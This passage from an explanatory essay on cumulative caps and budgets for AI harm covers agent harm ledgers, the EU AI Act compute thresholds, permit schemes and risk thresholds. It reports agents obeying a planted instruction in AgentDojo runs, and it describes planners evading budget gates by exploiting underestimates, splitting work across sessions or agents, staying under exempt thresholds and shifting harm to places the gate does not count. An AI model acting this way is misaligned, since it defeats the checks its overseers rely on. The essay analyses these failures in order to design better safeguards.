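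Copies are also more likely to misbehave together than they would be if their errors were independent. Mohammadi examined recorded runs from AgentDojo in which agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84 per cent of the agents took the same outside action.

A shared ledger adds little delay on a single computer. Mohammadi measured 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge, without saving it to disk or coordinating with other machines. If the copies run in different places and lose their connection to the ledger, they must either stop or act without checking the balance. The town can give each copy 5 units in advance and subtract them from the shared balance immediately. Three disconnected copies can then use at most 15 units, and the cap still holds.

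### Harms without a common unit

The gate has to subtract an amount for each action, but different kinds of harm, such as a leaked password and a worn pipe, have no obvious common unit. Regulators keep separate accounts for nitrogen and phosphorus in the Chesapeake Bay, and for radiation doses to workers' individual organs. An AI system can likewise have an account for each kind of harm, with the gate allowing an action only if it fits within all of them. Du and colleagues keep each quantity separate in this way, and Mohammadi suggests doing so for money, lost data, service failures and legal exposure.

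Separate accounts can understate the harm to one person, because somebody who suffers 90 per cent of the permitted harm in each of five accounts is within every limit. Radiation rules address this by weighting organ doses by risk and adding them into a whole-body figure, but this depends on having cancer statistics to set the weights.

The gradual narrowing of views that Li and colleagues describe is hard to cap even within a single account. One of their examples is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. If the gate counted each sympathetic reply against the cap, it would count helpful conversations too, and studies of AI companions have found that users feel less lonely shortly after using them. Li and colleagues argue that an assessment must first specify the bad outcome and then examine whether AI use contributes to it. Until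 someone has done that, there is no reliable measure on which to base a cap.

### Estimates that err in the planner's favour

A planner that searches for cheap schedules will tend to find those whose wear the gate underestimates. Engineers could accept random errors in the gate's estimates if the planner instead chose schedules at random.

Suppose the planner considers 100 schedules that would each cause 0.3 units of wear, and the gate's estimates have independent errors of typically 10 per cent. The lowest estimate will be about 0.225. If the planner picks the schedule with the lowest estimate every day, the pipes will have burst by the time the ledger shows 900 units, because the true wear will be 1,200. The engineers' 10 per cent margin would have been enough for a planner that didn't search among schedules.

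Adding a safety allowance to each estimate helps only if the allowance is large enough. An allowance that makes each bound hold 95 per cent of the time raises the chosen schedule's charge to about 0.27, which is still too low. The engineers need a bound that holds for all 100 schedules at once, which takes an allowance about twice as large. Chen makes the related point that statistical calibration usually assumes future actions resemble past ones, and can fail when the planner reacts to the charges.

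Setting the charges too high is safer than setting them too low, because the company would notice blocked purchases and could correct the charges. When Mohammadi halved the correct charges in the purchasing simulation, losses exceeded the limit in 32 per cent of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed it. When the charges were four times too high, the agents carried out only 5 per cent of the proposed purchases by value.

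### Harms that interact

The proof adds up charges, but harms often depend on each other. To account for this, the gate can charge each action for the increase in total harm, given everything that has already happened. Suppose that running the pumps at high pressure for h hours in a day causes h² / 100 units of wear, so ten hours cause 1 unit. If the gate charged each of ten one-hour requests as though it were the first, the charges would total only 0.1 units. If it charges for the increase each time, the charges are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19, which add up to 1.

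These increases add up to the total however the planner divides the work. Chen proves this for actions within one boundary, such as one company's payments in one month. The planner can still avoid the limit by opening a new session or going through another agent, unless the boundary includes those.

The same method handles the agent that reads credentials and then sends an email. Reading them doesn't count toward the limit, but the gate records the read and counts the next email toward the limit as a possible leak. This works only for combinations that the engineers have thought of.

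With some measures of risk, the combined risk of several actions can also exceed the sum of their individual risks. For each purchase, Mohammadi's ledger charges the loss that has a 95 per cent chance of not being exceeded. If a purchase has a 4 per cent chance of losing $100,000, that figure is zero. For two such independent purchases, the chance of at least one loss is 7.8 per cent, so the combined figure is $100,000, although the ledger has charged nothing. Expected harms can be added without this problem, which is an advantage of the weaker guarantee.

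The most serious case is a shared cause that makes every loss worse. In another of Mohammadi's simulations, the event that set off the purchases also cut the amount the company could recover from 75 per cent of their value to 25 per cent. Losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs. Raising the charges during the event helped only if the company recognised the event almost immediately.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, add up an AI system's risks from its data, hardware and model. They concede that the sum is a practical way to divide a budget and does not imply that the parts are independent. They count the effects of interactions under whichever part the rating procedure assigns them to. That is enough for setting budgets, but a developer who replaces one part may wrongly expect the other two figures to stay the same.

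### Harms that nobody charges

A cap gives the planner a reason to move harm to wherever the gate doesn't count it. Pipe wear falls if the AI system keeps the water pressure low. But houses on the hill then have weak taps, and dirty groundwater can seep into leaking pipes, while the wear account would show only the reduced wear.

The budget guarantee covers only the harm that the gate counts against the budget. Counting risk this way can push the planner towards actions with worse results elsewhere, and the planner may stop working if it has no less risky alternative. Chen therefore doesn't claim that a budget makes an AI system safer overall.

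Exempt categories cause a similar problem. In *Insuring Every Action*, payments below a fixed amount count as approved in advance and use none of the agent's budget. Unless another rule adds them up, an agent could issue a thousand refunds just below that amount. Chen does prevent one form of abuse by keeping the threshold fixed, so a larger remaining budget can't make large refunds count as small ones.

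Mohammadi counts any action that the system can't classify against the limit at the highest rate that could apply to it. This covers unfamiliar actions, but not unfamiliar consequences of ordinary ones. The engineers can add a minimum pressure and an account for water quality, but the planner may then cause a different problem, such as waking the neighbours by running the pumps at night. The engineers would learn of it from complaints, because the gate doesn't measure noise.

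## Totals and rates in rules and proposals for AI

The pump gate's limit can be based on wear because engineers know how to estimate it. Nobody has a comparable measure of the harm an AI model may do, so lawmakers mostly use the amount of arithmetic needed to train it. This is measured in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. Developers can measure a model's *training compute*, the number of operations used to train it, and can forecast it before training begins.

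The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half its peak speed would reach that total in about 23 days. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

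The Act's threshold applies to a running total of training operations, as a cumulative cap does. A developer that crosses it takes on new duties but may continue training. Each model has its own total, so a company could train a hundred models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each, or 9 × 10²⁶ in all, without crossing the threshold.

### What the European total includes

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating private training data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

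Developers do not have to count tests of the model or failed experiments whose only result was what their researchers learned. Leaving out tests makes sense because counting them would give developers a reason to test less.

They can also leave out the training of a larger model when a smaller one learns from it, which is called *distillation*. A company could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model, then pass on much of its ability to a small one with 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. But counting the larger model's training would put every model distilled from it above the threshold, however weak.

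The Commission offers a simple way to estimate the total:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must estimate a model's training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent, so a company could report 9 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that really took 1.17 × 10²⁵. Unlike river pollution plans, the Act doesn't set aside a margin of safety for such errors. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

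#### When the model changes hands

The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model, so fine-tuning a year after release still counts toward the model's total.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead.

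Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and ten companies modify it in turn, each adding 9 × 10²⁴. The total is then 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, four times the original amount, but no company has added more than a third of the original amount. The Commission could still find that one of the companies made a significant difference, since the one-third test is only indicative. It currently expects few modifications to meet the test.

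The engineers avoided this problem by attaching the wear account to the pipes, so a new AI system inherits the old one's record.

### A total and a speed in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used two thresholds for reporting to the government. One applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The other applied to computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

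At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Because of the speed threshold, the government could learn of a large cluster before anyone had trained a model on it. The owner of a cluster half as fast didn't have to report it, but a developer who trained a model on it for 23 days would have reached the threshold for models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but has no threshold for speed. The total includes operations from both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

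### A hard cap and a speed limit

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI, proposes limits that would stop developers. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), he suggests a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the compute behind any model's output and a rate limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on running it, both adjustable. He wants the United States, China and other countries to agree on such limits to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

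A regulator could enforce part of this by licensing each chip to perform a set number of operations, after which the chip would need new permission. This resembles the pump gate, except that it counts operations instead of harm.

A system running at Aguirre's speed limit would perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days and about 3.2 × 10²⁷ in a year. The proposal doesn't cap the total over several years or the number of separate systems. This fits the danger that worries him most, because one system that escaped control could do enormous damage on its own. Addressing damage that builds up slowly would also require tracking a cumulative total.

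### Tradable permits for training

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a cap on all high-stakes training runs together. A regulator would decide which runs qualify and how much compute they may use within a given period. Developers would need permits, which they could trade, and independent evaluators would assess how risky each developer's work is:

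permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

A developer with strong safeguards would have a lower multiplier and need fewer permits. Under the AI Act, safeguards don't exempt a model from the systemic-risk category, but they can help its developer meet the duties that come with it.

The multiplier rewards safety work, but it also means the cap doesn't fix the amount of compute. If every developer's multiplier fell from 1 to 0.5, the same permits would cover twice as much training. If the true risk per operation had fallen by only a quarter, total risk would rise by half. For the cap to limit total risk, evaluators would need to be right on average, and developers would gain whenever an error set their multiplier too low.

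Trading could also let one company buy most of the permits and train a single enormous model, because a cap on total compute doesn't separately limit each run. Banking, which Christoph doesn't discuss, would let a company save permits from several periods for one run. If the main danger comes from the most capable model, the scheme also needs a ceiling on each run.

Christoph acknowledges that "Compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work into smaller runs to avoid the rules. He sees permits as one layer among others, including evaluations and incident reports.

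### Allowances that grow with use

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose limiting the electric power used to run models (inference), to reduce AI's energy use and help small companies and universities compete. They would exempt training because they fear a cap there would harm research. They estimate that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ operations a year to answer users' prompts, as much as Aguirre would allow for a whole training run.

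Each year companies would receive free allowances, which they could trade or bank:

allowances = operations performed × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

Despite the name, this is an intensity limit, because a company that doubles its operations eventually receives twice as many allowances. The benchmark is supposed to fall as technology improves, but if it fell by 20 per cent while use grew by 50 per cent, total allowances would still rise by 20 per cent.

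Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to show that companies would compute less under their scheme. A company chooses the number of operations x to make

−1 / xᵏ − a × x

as large as possible. The first term is the model's error, which shrinks with more compute at a speed set by k, and a is the cost of each operation. The best choice is x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)). If the company can buy or sell allowances at a price b per operation, each one costs it a + b, and the best choice falls to

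x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, the company cuts its compute use from 10 units to 7.1. It can still end up better off by selling its unused allowances.

The formula for x doesn't include the number of allowances. The whole reduction in compute comes from the price b, which Bornstein and Bedi assume rather than derive from the supply of allowances. In this model, a tax of the same size would reduce compute just as much.

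The model also covers only one year, so it leaves out banking and next year's free allowances. If a company that meets the benchmark gets one more operation's worth of allowances next year for each extra operation it runs today, it recovers most of the price. At 5 per cent interest, the net price falls from 0.01 to about 0.0005, and the company would cut its compute only from 10 to 9.8. The scheme would still reward companies for using less power per operation, which is its main aim, but it wouldn't hold down the total.

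### Budgets for estimated losses

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* borrows most directly from carbon budgets. This website proposes that governments limit the total risk from AI and divide it among sectors, companies and individual systems, which could trade their shares. For a company starting today, it suggests a monthly ceiling on the combined risk from all its AI systems, measured in dollars and reduced by 10 per cent every year.

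The yearly reduction keeps the total finite, as the shrinking daily ceiling on pipe wear does. A company that starts at $1 million a month could create at most $120 million of risk over all future years, ten times its first year's budget. If the company stopped reducing the ceiling after five years, the total would again grow without limit. The site has no rule for unused budget. It discusses offsets, with which a company would pay for safety measures elsewhere, and notes that these have the same problems as carbon offsets.

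Risk in dollars reflects harm more directly than a count of operations does, but it is much harder to measure. The site says that estimates would rest on tests, scenarios and expert judgement, and a companion page, Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, calls verification the weakest link in AI safety. The companion page recommends *Euler allocation*, a method banks use to divide a total risk among its parts so that the shares add up exactly. If two independent investments have typical losses of 3 and 4, their combined typical loss is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the method assigns 9/5 = 1.8 to the first and 16/5 = 3.2 to the second. The method needs a risk measure that doubles when every part doubles, and nobody has shown that the risks of AI systems behave that way.

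| | What it counts | Period | Unused allowance | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training operations | Life of one model | Not applicable | Compute, because the threshold only triggers duties |
| Aguirre | Operations in total and per second | Life of a model, and each second | No rule | Years of use and number of separate systems |
| Christoph | Risk-weighted training operations | A set period | No rule | The total over many periods |
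| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for running models | One year | Banked | Use, because allowances follow it |
| Delegation Risk Framework | Estimated losses in dollars | One month | No rule | Harm that the estimates miss |

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every h months, a cap of C operations allows, after t months, as much performance as

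C × 2^(t/h)

operations would have bought at the start. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that h was about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At eight months, Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ would after three years allow a model that would have needed 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations when the cap began. Across the range, the cap would loosen by a factor of between 6 and 150.

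The estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023, so the current pace may differ. Even at the slowest rate in the range, a regulator who wanted to hold performance constant would have to cut the cap by about 45 per cent a year. The carbon budget also shrinks when scientists revise it, but it would be useless for planning if it were wrong by that much every year.

As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford large training runs. Aguirre cites a study which found that the cost of a given computing performance falls by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about a third as much after three years.

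A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced, while models below it become more capable. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the European threshold to spare their companies. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass it and the Commission had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

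Aguirre, in contrast, expects that his cap may have to come down. Raising a threshold makes sense if its purpose is to pick out the few leading models each year, but a limit meant to keep any model from becoming too dangerous has to fall as algorithms improve.

Compute can also be a poor guide to harm at any given moment. If the town capped the pumps' electricity instead of the pipes' wear, the limit would work fairly well on ordinary days, because pumping harder uses more electricity and causes more wear. But the AI system proposed reversing the flow in the old iron main to save electricity, which would cause 182.6 units of wear. Similarly, a model that needs little compute may do more damage than a larger one if it has fewer safeguards or access to more sensitive systems.

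### Limits on risk itself

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit. It proposes using compute only as a first filter, to find models that need a closer look. Capability thresholds are abilities that make extra safeguards necessary, such as being able to help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Risk thresholds directly set the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm.

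Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that fixes its risk threshold in advance can't adjust it to suit a model it wants to release. Risk thresholds also let the company focus its safety work where the risk is greatest. The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably, and a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

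In other industries, the total risk that a rate limit allows depends on how many hours or years it applies to. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At 50 million flight-hours a year, that allows one such failure from a given cause every twenty years, and at 100 million, one every ten. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Someone who faced exactly that risk from one plant for forty years would have a 0.4 per cent chance of dying from it.

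Regulators can calculate a total from either limit because they can count flight-hours and plants, but nobody knows how many AI models companies will release or how many copies of each will run.

### Added risk and a moving baseline

One example from Koessler and colleagues is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The rule's effect depends on what the developer compares the new system with.

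Suppose that without AI the chance of a serious attack is 1 per cent a year, and each new model may add 0.1 percentage points. After forty releases, the highest chance the rule allows is:

| Comparison for each new model | Highest yearly chance |
|---|---|
| The world with all earlier models already released | 5% |
| The world without AI, judging each model alone | 1.1% to 5% |
| The world without AI, judging all models together | 1.1% |

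In the first row, the baseline rises with every release, so the total has no limit. The second row gives a range because models may help the same attackers or different ones. Forty equally capable models may be little worse than one if an attacker gains nothing from a second model, but the risks add up if each model reaches new people. Only the last row caps the total.

AI companies publish safety frameworks that state which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 compared the help a model would give a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. This fixed baseline keeps the standard from changing as models improve, but the standard applies to each model separately.

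The same document also let the baseline move in one situation. If another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, provided it said so publicly, judged that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remained more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which a model can hardly do if a competitor's model already enables it.

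A reasonable argument for such provisions is that if anyone can already download a dangerous model, a company that withholds an equally capable one protects few people and denies everyone else its benefits. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and several slightly different models that each add little risk can together add a lot. Companies would also have to judge their competitors' safeguards from the outside.

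The AI Act also uses a moving baseline. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to change over time. A model that is among the most advanced this year could fall outside the definition a few years later and still be just as capable of harm.

A moving baseline would let daily wear on the pumps rise gradually. Suppose the engineers approve each new version of the AI system if it raises daily wear by no more than 10 per cent over the previous version. A system that starts at 0.2 units a day could pass 1 unit a day with its seventeenth update, even though every update met the test. The ten-year cap avoids this problem because it counts all the wear since the first day.
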